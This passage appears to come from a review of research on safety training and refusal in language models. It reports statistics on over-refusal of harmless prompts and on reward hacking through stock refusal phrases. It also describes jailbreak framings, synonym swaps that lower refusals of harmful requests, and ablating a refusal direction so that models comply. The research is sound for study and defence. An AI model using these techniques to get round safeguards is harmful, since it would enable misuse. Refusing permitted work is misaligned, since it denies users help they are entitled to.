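| PPO with matched data | 4% | 57% | 0% | 25.3% |

In both kinds of training, the matched data cut refusals of harmless prompts but also reduced safety. SorryBench "attack success" rose from 1.4% to 8.0% after SFT and from 8.2% to 25.3% after PPO. Xue and colleagues scored replies by matching refusal phrases, so these figures measure lost refusals rather than harm.

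Some refusals of harmful requests may have depended on the same harmless cues, which would explain the drop in safety. Once training teaches the model to answer prompts about filing cabinets, it has to recognise a request to rob one by the harmful part, and sometimes it fails. Less closely matched data had the opposite effect. When Xue and colleagues trained on the second- and third-level rewordings, SorryBench attack success fell to 3.5% and 4.2%, but refusals on Koala rose to 55% and 60%, about the same as with Alpaca.

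The paper also reports that the method brought refusal of harmless prompts "below the baseline level", but its tables, which use "baseline" for the model before safety training, do not support this. After SFT with matched data, the Llama 3 model refused more than the baseline on all five harmless tests, and a Qwen2.5 model refused more on four and the same on the fifth. In the paper's other experiments, models trained with matched data refused less than the baseline in only two of ten comparisons, one by less than a percentage point. The claim would be true if "baseline" meant the models trained with Alpaca.

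Simple cues do not easily explain the mathematics column. School arithmetic has little in common with requests for help with crime, yet the model refused 96% of it after SFT with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical words such as "inject" and "drop" have dangerous senses, which could explain refusals of database questions (99%) but hardly of arithmetic. Refusal seems to have spread far beyond features specific to the harmful prompts. After PPO, the model still refused 98% of the suspicious-looking prompts but no mathematics and few ordinary requests, which is much closer to what we would expect if specific cues triggered refusal. PPO's drift penalty or its use of the model's own answers might have limited the spread, but the study did not test the cause.

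### Harmless twins in reinforcement learning

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a more direct sign of triggers after reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4o as the judge that supplied the reward. The trained model refused 98.7% of harmful prompts, but it also refused 94.7% of their harmless counterparts, which contained the same sensitive words.

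Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse in response to certain words because neural networks tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, and the presence of a word is simpler than the purpose of a request. A model that refuses whenever certain words appear soon earns nearly the full reward on harmful training prompts. Once almost every answer is a refusal with the same score, GRPO has few differences in score to learn from, so training does little to push the model towards reading intent. Their training run fits this explanation. Between about 40 and 100 steps, the reward was already close to its maximum while false refusals kept rising, and after that the training signal faded. They call the theoretical part of this explanation heuristic.

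Adding harmless requests that share words with harmful prompts to training restores the model's incentive to look beyond those words, because refusing a harmless request now loses reward. For each harmful prompt, Liu and colleagues identified the words that most affected the refusal and had GPT-4o write a harmless request containing them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 harmful prompts and 220 of these harmless requests. Its average false refusal rate on three tests fell from 74.3% to 28.7%, while the share of harmful prompts it withstood fell only from 99.9% to 98.4%. However, the model then depended more on the formatting around a chat message. Removing that formatting lowered safety by 12.9 points, compared with 6.5 points without the added harmless requests.

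Having twins at all did more to reduce false refusals than the choice of words did. In a version of the experiment with SFT, twins built around randomly chosen words lowered false refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, and twins built around the influential words lowered them to 28.0%. The random words also reduced safety more. The share of harmful prompts the model withstood fell from 90.2% to 80.2% with random words and to 85.9% with influential ones.

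### Harmful and harmless prompts on one subject

The twins share words with harmful prompts. A developer may also need a model to refuse some requests about a subject and answer others that have most of the same content. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried this with politics. They wanted their model to refuse requests for manipulation, propaganda or targeted persuasion but answer factual questions about the same elections and policies. Whoever deploys the model decides which requests it should refuse, and the experiment tests only whether training can make the model follow that decision.

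One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on tens of thousands of harmful political prompts, paired with refusals the model had written when instructed to refuse. Refusal of such prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests, most of whose prompts have nothing to do with politics, fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Much of this apparent gain in safety may have come from a general readiness to refuse, rather than from a lesson about harm that carried over from politics. The same model's refusal rate also rose from 2% to 74% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words or subjects.

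To correct this near the political boundary, López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. The refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on harmless prompts and from 91.9% to 87.7% on harmful ones. Some drop on harmful prompts would be expected if a few of those refusals had depended on the subject alone.

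On harmless prompts, the training penalised any change in the original model's next-token probabilities rather than simply rewarding a given answer, which helps to keep refusal from spreading. The source of the answers also seemed to matter. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced general harmless answers written by another model with Qwen3-8B's own, checked by a classifier, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Because the two sets differed in both source and checking, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The study covers one subject and mostly one model, and it did not use reinforcement learning.

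### Stock refusal phrases

Changing the prompts can weaken a trigger, but the refusals themselves can also be part of the problem because many begin with nearly the same words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock statement, such as an apology followed by "I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. Each version of the training data used the same harmful prompts and changed only the form of the answers.

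Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts with the statement and rationale together, 48% with the statement alone, and 71% with the rationale alone. Moving the statement from the start of the answer to the end raised the rate from 39% to 60%. Mistral-7B also answered more of the prompts with the rationale alone (75%) than with both (49%).

A model trained only on rationales still declines harmful requests, explaining the danger instead of giving instructions. On one set of harmful prompts, the Llama model complied with 2% whether it was trained on full refusals or on rationales alone. On another, it complied with 2% after training on full refusals and 6% after training on rationales. On four sets of harder prompts, many of them meant to get around safety training, the averages were 21% and 20%, respectively. So training on rationales alone reduced false refusals with little or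 no loss of safety, at least for small models and direct requests of the kind in these tests.

Refusals also depended on how specific the rationale was. When the rationale named the action in the request, such as counterfeiting money, the Llama model answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". Naming the action gives the model information about why one prompt calls for a refusal and another with similar words does not. It also slightly raised compliance with harmful prompts, from 3% to 4% on one set and from 2% to 5% on the other.

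Repeating the same opening seems to contribute as much to refusals of harmless prompts as the wording of the refusal does. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the Llama model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different ones, each followed by the same rationale, raised the rate from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone. A likely reason is that with a fixed opening, much of the task becomes deciding the first few words. The model needs only some cue for when to use the opening, and alarming words provide one, whereas a rationale about counterfeiting is harder to produce from a cue alone.

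The best evidence that a stock phrase attaches to a particular word comes from an experiment with five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, Kim and Kim took the rationale-only answers and added the stock refusal only where the prompt contained that word, which changed about 51 of the 256 answers. They then trained a model on the edited answers and tested it on 50 harmless prompts per word.

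Every model complied less often with harmless prompts containing its own word. Compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 80% to 70% for "drug", from 64% to 52% for "steal" and from 82% to 76% for "kill". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in models with the phrase attached to other words, so only about 6 points of the drop, or three prompts out of 50, seem specific to the word. Even so, the experiment changed only the answers to prompts with a chosen word, and refusals changed mainly for that word. This supports a causal claim about training that comparisons between finished models cannot support.

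### When the cues are missing

These experiments all concern excess refusals, where a harmless prompt contains a trigger. They do not show that a model would answer a harmful prompt without the trigger. Either a certain word or a harmful purpose could be enough to cause a refusal, in which case removing the word from a harmful prompt would make no difference. The drops in safety from matched data and harmless pairs suggest that some refusals may depend on the cues, but testing this requires harmful requests whose wording changes while their intent stays the same.

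Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, replaced one word in each of several hundred harmful prompts with a milder synonym. They tested eight open chat models as released, each with its developer's own mix of training, and sampled ten replies to every prompt. All eight models refused less often after the change. The drops for the five models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family were as follows.

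| Qwen3.5 model, in parameters | Drop in refusal of harmful prompts |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 15.7 points |
| 2 billion | 19.5 points |
| 4 billion | 11.4 points |
| 9 billion | 9.1 points |
| 27 billion | 7.6 points |

Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, the larger ones depended less on the single word. They may be better at recognising the request from the rest of the prompt, though their training may also have differed. The largest model still showed the effect, but most of its refusals remained.

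Some of the drop probably occurred because the edits changed what the prompts asked for. A milder word can make a request milder, and then refusing less often is not an error. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models judge whether each edited prompt still made the same request. One accepted 58% of the edits to harmful prompts and the other accepted 71%. Among edits that both accepted, refusal fell by between 1 and 10 points across the eight models. For about a quarter of the prompts, the key word had no suitable synonym because it named the harm.

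Models also seldom gave harmful answers when they stopped refusing. The share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmful rose by at most 4 percentage points in any model, and by 0.4 points in the largest Qwen3.5 model. A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a sentence declining the request, so replies that changed the subject or gave only safe information did not count.

The opposite edit had larger effects. Zhang and colleagues took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models answered at least some of the time and added an unrelated alarming word to the end of each. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. One of the models refused more often even when it could identify the word as out of place if asked separately.

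Changing single words is only one of many ways to reword a request without changing its intent. In Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 52.6% of 647 harmful requests at least once in eight attempts when the wording only implied the aim, and 1.9% when it stated the aim bluntly. By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful prompts with and without alarming words and found that one model refused 100% of both, while another refused 66% with the words and 59% without. Because the first model refused every prompt, its results could not show whether the words increased refusals, but the second model's results suggest that the words themselves contribute little when the harm is otherwise clear.

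These findings are compatible. A model can refuse a prompt that states a harmful aim in ordinary words, as long as it understands the sentence. Leaving the aim implied removes much more information than avoiding an alarming word does, because the model then has to infer what the answer would be used for. Missed refusals may therefore depend most on whether the prompt states the harmful purpose explicitly. An explicit statement is much closer to intent than the word "shoot" is, but a user can have a harmful intent without stating it.

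It is less certain that safety training creates this dependence than that it creates excess refusals. Zhang and colleagues note that their experiments do not show that safety training causes the dependence. A base model has already learned from its pretraining text which words go with danger, and safety training might only connect refusal to those associations. The researchers propose measuring the same sensitivity at several points during safety training to see when it appears.

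## Whether refusal carries over to unfamiliar framings

If refusal depends partly on surface cues, a model may refuse one version of a request and answer another. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same harmful requests in several framings. They learn more by training the model on some framings and testing it on others, because then they know which framings the training covered.

### The same requests in four forms

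*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 chat models on 1,442 harmful requests. Each model received the requests plainly and inside six known jailbreak framings, including role play. The models also had to choose between a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and judge whether a given answer was safe. The table shows how often five of the models failed.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak framings | Choosing an answer | Judging an answer |
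| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0.02% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 12% | 56% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2% | 7% | 66% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3% | 47% | 15% | 40% |

Mou and colleagues tested the models as their developers had released them, so their training differs. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had gone through RLHF. None of the 13 models failed on more than 3% of the plain requests, so all of them would have looked safe in a test with only plain requests. Under the jailbreak framings, their failure rates ranged from almost zero to 47%.

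The exact rates depend on which model judges the replies. In a variant of the jailbreak test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate ranged from 15% to 39% across four judge models, though all four ranked the six tested models in the same order.

The last two columns measure whether a model recognises harm, which is a different skill from refusing. Llama 3 8B chose the wrong answer more often than random guessing would, yet it withstood the jailbreak framings better than GPT-4 did. Some of the errors were refusals to answer. Llama 2 13B failed on 32% of the choices, and in 44% of those failures it made no choice.

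Text unrelated to the request also affected how often models failed. When Mou and colleagues added a system prompt that described the model as an AI assistant, failures under the jailbreak framings fell in all 13 models, for example from 40% to 19% in Qwen1.5-14B. When they then added three harmless worked examples, failures rose again in all ten open models, reaching 36% in Qwen1.5-14B.

These averages show that framing matters, but not whether a model that refuses a particular request in one form will refuse it in every form.

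### Passing every version of a request

For their scores by intent, Wang and colleagues used AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, to build groups of prompts that shared an intent. Some prompts used formats that a simple rule can mark, such as multiple choice. The rest were open requests in common jailbreak framings, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers to those. In one published example, a user says that corrupt officials are covering up water pollution in a town and asks for help making a fake official website to alert people. A good response declines to make the website, despite the motive, and suggests lawful ways to warn people.

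OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handled 84% of the prompts correctly but passed only 18% of the groups, since one wrong response fails the whole group. GPT-5 scored 85% on prompts and 27% on groups, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% and 7%. Wang and colleagues tested the models as released, and the developers have only partly described how they trained them. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The distance between 84% and 18% looks like evidence that particular framings defeat GPT-5.2, but simple arithmetic can account for it. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of versions in a group. Their percentages fit 104 groups of ten. If a model handles each prompt correctly with probability p, and its failures are independent of one another, it passes a group of n prompts with probability

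pⁿ

For GPT-5.2, the formula gives 0.842¹⁰, or about 0.18, which matches the observed rate. By the same formula, a model would have to handle about 99% of prompts correctly to pass 90% of the groups.

If failures were not independent, the same 84% average could produce very different group scores. A model would pass 84% of the groups if all its failures fell on the same few intents, and none if it always failed on one framing. The observed 18% is about what independent failures would produce, but that does not show that all the framings are equally hard. Suppose GPT-5.2 handled five framings correctly 95% of the time and the other five 73% of the time. The average would still be 84%, and the expected group score would be 16%, compared with 17% if every framing were at 84%, a difference of one or two groups in 104. Separate failure rates for each framing would show whether some framings are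 harder, but the published scores combine them.

The group score is still a reasonable measure of risk, since a person who wants a harmful answer can try ten framings and needs only one to work. But a model can also fail a group by picking the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, so GPT-5.2 may not have given harmful help in all of the 82% of groups it failed.

### Training on some framings and testing on others

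Stronger evidence comes from models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics tasks. Both the training data and the tests contained several versions of each task.

A rule scored answers to the multiple-choice versions of the safety prompts. For the open versions, a frozen copy of Qwen-2.5-14B estimated whether each answer was safe in ten categories, such as fraud and self-harm. An unsafe answer received −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe one that was also constructive, for instance by offering a legal alternative, 2.5. Any answer in the required format received another 1.25. The reward used no human comparisons, so the study tests preference optimisation with an AI judge and is only indirect evidence about RLHF.

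The trained model handled 97% of prompts correctly and passed 71% of the groups on a test set built in the same way as the training prompts. On a second test set, which Wang and colleagues built with different language models and procedures, it handled 73% of prompts correctly and passed 14% of the groups.

The group scores may exaggerate or understate the drop, because groups in the two sets may differ in size. On the second set, GPT-5 handled 84% of the prompts but passed only 18% of the groups. Every failed group contains at least one failed prompt, so the groups must average more than five prompts each, though the exact number is unclear. Per-prompt scores avoid this problem, and the trained model's per-prompt error rate rose from 3% to 27%.

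The second set was not much harder in itself. GPT-5.2 handled 84% of the prompts in one set and 85% in the other, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it was not trained on either. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 61% to 53%, so the new prompts may be somewhat harder for a model of this size. But the GRPO model fell by 24 points, probably mostly because its training had fitted it closely to the familiar prompts.

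Some of the training carried over to unfamiliar framings. Compared with the chat version, the nearest baseline in the published results, the GRPO model scored 36 points higher per prompt on familiar framings and 20 points higher on unfamiliar ones, so more than half of the per-prompt improvement carried over. Its group score was 71 points higher on familiar framings but only 12 points higher on unfamiliar ones. The per-prompt score is the better guide to how the model responds to a user who asks once. The group score is more relevant to a user who keeps rewording the request, and by that measure the training achieved little outside the framings it covered.

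Wang and colleagues call the second set "out of distribution", meaning that it differs from the training data, but the difference may have been modest. The prompts cover the same three subject areas, and the definition requires only that they be generated by a different model and built in a different way. It does not require a new language or a new kind of task, where mismatched generalisation could cause more failures. Even so, training on several versions of each request did not by itself make the model respond reliably to the intent they shared.

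### How a penalty on differences can backfire

One remedy is to penalise the model for treating versions of a request differently. Wang and colleagues tried an existing penalty of this kind, V-REx, which adds the variance between framings to the training loss. Let the risk R be the average reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. With one multiple-choice version, a, and one open version, o, the loss is

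½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, as an invented example with error rates as the risks, that a model wrongly answers 10% of multiple-choice questions about forged sick notes and complies with 50% of open requests for one. With λ = 5, the average risk is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.2, so the loss is 0.5. If the multiple-choice error rate then rises to 30% while compliance with open requests stays at 50%, the average risk rises to 0.4 but the penalty shrinks to 0.05. The loss therefore falls to 0.45 even though the model has become worse.

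A small increase in R_a changes the loss at the rate

½ − (λ/2)(R_o − R_a)

This is negative when λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), which is 2.5 in the example. Above that threshold, the loss rewards the model for getting worse on the version it handles well.

Improving the open version would also lower the loss, and in the example the incentive to improve it is three times as strong. Training can still make the multiple-choice answers worse if the open ones are hard to improve or their reward is unreliable. Wang and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, some change to the model's weights lowers the loss while making the multiple-choice version worse. The proof assumes that the two versions do not respond to weight changes in exactly parallel ways, and it does not show that training will make such a change.

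V-REx made the model worse in the experiment. The share of safety prompts the model handled correctly fell from 97% to 82% on the familiar set and from 73% to 62% on the unfamiliar set. In mathematics, where a rule can check most answers, the share of familiar groups the model passed fell only from 65% to 61%. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the penalty does the most harm when some rewards are much less reliable than others.

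The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker. The explanation predicts that answers to the rule-marked versions will get worse, but the main results combine them with the open versions. The threshold may also not have been reached. Total rewards ranged from −2 to 3.75, so the gap between two versions could be at most 5.75, and λ would have to be above 0.17 to reach the threshold. Wang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.0008 for their own penalty. If they gave V-REx a similar weight, the proof does not apply directly to that run, though the two numbers are only roughly comparable because GRPO rescales rewards.

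### Anchored penalties

Wang and colleagues' own method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the versions that a rule can mark as anchors and penalises only the open versions for differing from them. For one anchor and one open version, the penalty is

(R_o − sg[R_a])²

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". It leaves the value of R_a unchanged but tells the training algorithm to treat it as a constant when working out how to change the model. The gradient of the penalty is then

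2(R_o − R_a)∇R_o

where ∇R_o is the direction in which the open version's risk rises fastest. With V-REx there is also a term in ∇R_a, which can push the anchor's risk up. AIR has no such term. In the sick-note example, the penalty still depends on the gap between 10% and 50%, but the algorithm treats the 10% as a fixed target and can close the gap only by changing the open answers. Anchor performance could still fall, because all the versions share the same weights and a change meant for one can affect another.

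In each training step, the model writes three answers to each of several prompts from one group, which includes both anchor and open prompts. GRPO compares the answers to each prompt as usual. AIR then compares each open prompt's average reward with the anchors' average. If the open prompt's average is lower, AIR adds weight to its reward, which strengthens the incentive to improve on that prompt.

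If the open prompt has the higher average, the sign reverses and AIR makes that prompt's high-scoring answers less likely. Wang and colleagues intended this to limit reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well with the judge without being good. It could also penalize a model that really is better at refusing open requests than at answering multiple-choice questions, as some of the Llama models in *SG-Bench* seemed to be.

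The table gives the safety results. Wang and colleagues also tried every penalty with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole answers rather than single tokens.

| Training | Familiar prompts | Familiar groups | Other prompts | Other groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 97% | 71% | 73% | 14% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 82% | 35% | 62% | 9% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98% | 85% | 88% | 61% |
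| GSPO | 97% | 70% | 71% | 17% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 86% | 33% | 67% | 13% |
| GSPO with AIR | 99.8% | 98% | 93% | 64% |

Unlike all the other scores in the familiar group column, the unrounded V-REx scores, 35.40% and 33.20%, do not correspond to whole numbers of groups out of 104. They might be averages over several runs. The scores on the other set do not have this problem, and V-REx lowered those too, though only by four or five groups out of about a hundred.

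All six models trained on the same groups of prompts, so the differences between them come from the penalties, not the data. With GRPO, AIR reduced errors per prompt from 3.1% to 1.5% on the familiar set and from 27% to 12% on the unfamiliar set, roughly halving them on both. The model still failed almost eight times as often on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones, compared with almost nine times without AIR. Fewer errors per prompt would largely account for the much higher group score on the unfamiliar set.

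After training with AIR, the 14-billion-parameter model passed more than twice as many of the unfamiliar groups as GPT-5.2, which passed 26%. This does not show that it is safer in general, because it was trained on these kinds of question, including the multiple-choice ones, and GPT-5.2 was not, as far as is known.

### What the anchors contribute

To test the effect of the anchors, Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the reward for open prompts. They replaced the judge with a rule that gave the maximum reward to any answer containing a stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The rule for the anchors stayed accurate. Both GRPO alone and GRPO with AIR soon earned nearly the maximum reward under the broken rule, but the model trained with AIR did much better when a stricter judge assessed the answers. The model trained with GRPO alone had learned to produce the phrase without reliably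 giving a safe answer. With AIR, some of what the model learned from the anchors seems to have carried over to the open prompts, even though the reward for those prompts was almost useless.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, a long list of numbers, was from the average for that prompt's group. The mean distance was 86.5 after GRPO and 71.5 after GRPO with AIR, so versions of the same request had more similar internal states in the later stages of the network when AIR was used. They take this as a sign that AIR makes the model respond to the underlying intent.

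A shorter distance has other possible explanations. All the states, including those for unrelated requests, might have moved closer together. Comparing distances within groups with distances between groups would show whether they had. The states at the last token also reflect what the model is about to write, so they could be similar only because the model is about to refuse every version of a request.

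A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of any published test of over-refusal, given that the safety reward went only to safe answers. The model kept its ability in mathematics, with 94% accuracy per prompt on the familiar set after AIR, so it did not refuse everything. But this is weak evidence against over-refusal, because one of Xue and colleagues' models also answered every mathematics problem while refusing nearly all harmless prompts that looked suspicious. The models trained with AIR may have learned to recognise harmful intent under many framings, or they may have learned that these framings usually call for a refusal. Testing harmless requests in the same jailbreak framings would show which is true, as the harmless control did for Claude v1.3.

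The penalty is also suitable only if every version in a group deserves the same response. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they made λ too large, and they suggest that a strong penalty suppresses cues the model should act on. They tested one model family at one size, so it is unclear whether a larger model, better able to recognise intent, would need the penalty as much.

### Reports on newer models

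Developers' reports on newer models mostly give overall rates, which can stay the same while refusal improves under one framing and gets worse under another. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to harmful single-message requests slightly more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests on claude.ai. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

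OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates challenging prompts, fixed jailbreak prompts and multi-turn jailbreaks. This comes closer to testing framing. But scores on a fixed set of jailbreaks are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was trained on similar ones, as the difference between 97% and 73% in Wang and colleagues' experiment shows.

With commercial systems, it is also hard to tell whether the model itself refused, because developers often add classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers regardless of what the model has learned to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. If a request fails on Fable but succeeds on Mythos, the difference therefore comes from the safeguards, not from the underlying model's ability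 to recognise harm.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. It reports that an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, while variants with the full production safeguards refused the same task throughout. Testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model itself.

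After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Since this was the same benchmark that had exposed the weakness, the perfect score doesn't show whether the variant would also refuse the same requests in another form.

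## What the refusal decision reads inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases, so to distinguish them, researchers examine the numbers the model computes between reading the prompt and writing the first word of its answer.

### Activations, directions and probes

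A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often about 30 in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that is often 4,096 long in a model of that size. Each layer updates these activations, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The activation at the end of the prompt can therefore carry information about everything before it, and the model computes the first word of its reply from that activation.

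A feature such as harm rarely corresponds to a single number in the list. Researchers look for a direction instead, a pattern across all the numbers. A common method records activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, and subtracts the averages:

d = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference d would be (3, 0), and only the first number would distinguish the two groups. A new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along d.

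The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When they are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the score on the other. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 can be larger than chance would explain even though the directions are almost perpendicular.

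A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation h:

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes. One way to do this, called steering, is to add a direction to the activations. Refusal "reads" a feature of the activations if changing that feature while the model runs affects whether the model refuses.

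### A single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, refusal largely depended on one direction in the model's internal activations. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Six of the models had safety training through fine-tuning alone and seven through preference optimisation, including Llama 2 with RLHF, so the result is not specific to one kind of safety training.

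The finding doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues computed it as the difference between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so this difference mixes harm with refusal.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In chat models including Llama 2, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn and open the model's. They chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often when the markers were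 missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

Zhao and colleagues examined a model's activations at the end of the request and at the end of the whole prompt, a few tokens later. At each position, they located one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, these activations were closer to the cluster that matched the request's harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that matched the model's coming response.

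This gave the researchers a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make the model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed another test to tell their effects apart. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

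The test shows that the directions have different effects, but it is less reliable evidence of how the model represents harm. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. The direction seems to make words of refusal more likely, whatever they mean in context. In the discussion of an online post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the direction may work in this shallow way and left open whether models have any deeper concept of declining to answer.

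Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used that signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a prompt by whether its activation is closer to the cluster for harmful prompts or the one for harmless prompts. On persuasive jailbreak prompts, Latent Guard was 75% accurate with activations from Alibaba's Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, was 17.8% accurate. So for many of those prompts, the model contained the information it needed to refuse.

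### What exists before safety training

A base model has had no safety training, but its training text includes a great deal about crime and danger. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a harm direction in four small model families, each with a base version, a chat version and a version altered to stop refusing. Using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model, he found directions that ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 98% of the time on average. They worked as well in the altered versions as in the chat versions. In three of the four families, the base model's direction also worked almost as well in the chat version, though in Google's Gemma 3 the base and chat directions were 73 degrees apart.

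In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed this development across the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, has published versions from many points in the process. After pretraining, Ai2 trained the chat version with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and further reinforcement learning, so the study is evidence about modern post-training more than about the original RLHF recipe.

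Reblitz-Richardson built a "moral subspace" from three directions, each separating morally loaded text from neutral text of the same kind. One pair of sentences contrasts a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with one who waits for a traffic light. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace had a cosine of 0.869 with its final pretrained form, and by the end of pretraining the cosine was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's version), and later stages barely moved it.

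Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the base model from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Matched random comparisons rarely exceed about half that value, so the base model had a weak forerunner of the refusal direction. The two directions did not grow more alike over the 13 late pretraining checkpoints he examined, where the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Most of the refusal mechanism therefore seems to come from post-training.

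The paper exaggerates the contrast by putting the refusal direction's 0.155 next to the moral subspace's 0.999. The 0.999 is between two stages of pretraining, whereas the 0.155 is between the base model and the finished chat model. Between those same two models, the moral subspace's figure is about 0.757, still far higher than 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson also measured the two differently, averaging the moral directions over the words of a text but taking the refusal direction from the token just before the reply. A base model has had little training in preparing an assistant's answer at that token, so some of the change there could come from learning to chat rather than learning to refuse.

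*Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on the same model family, is consistent with this. Harm directions from late in pretraining could steer the finished chat model a little, and directions from any stage of post-training steered it much more effectively. Post-training seems to have strengthened the connection between harm and the model's behaviour, using a distinction that had already begun to form in pretraining.

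### What affects refusal in OLMo-3

To find out which information refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one about embezzling from an employer and one about managing the employer's money honestly. He copied activations from one request in a pair into the model's processing of the other. He then measured how far this moved the model along its refusal direction and along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

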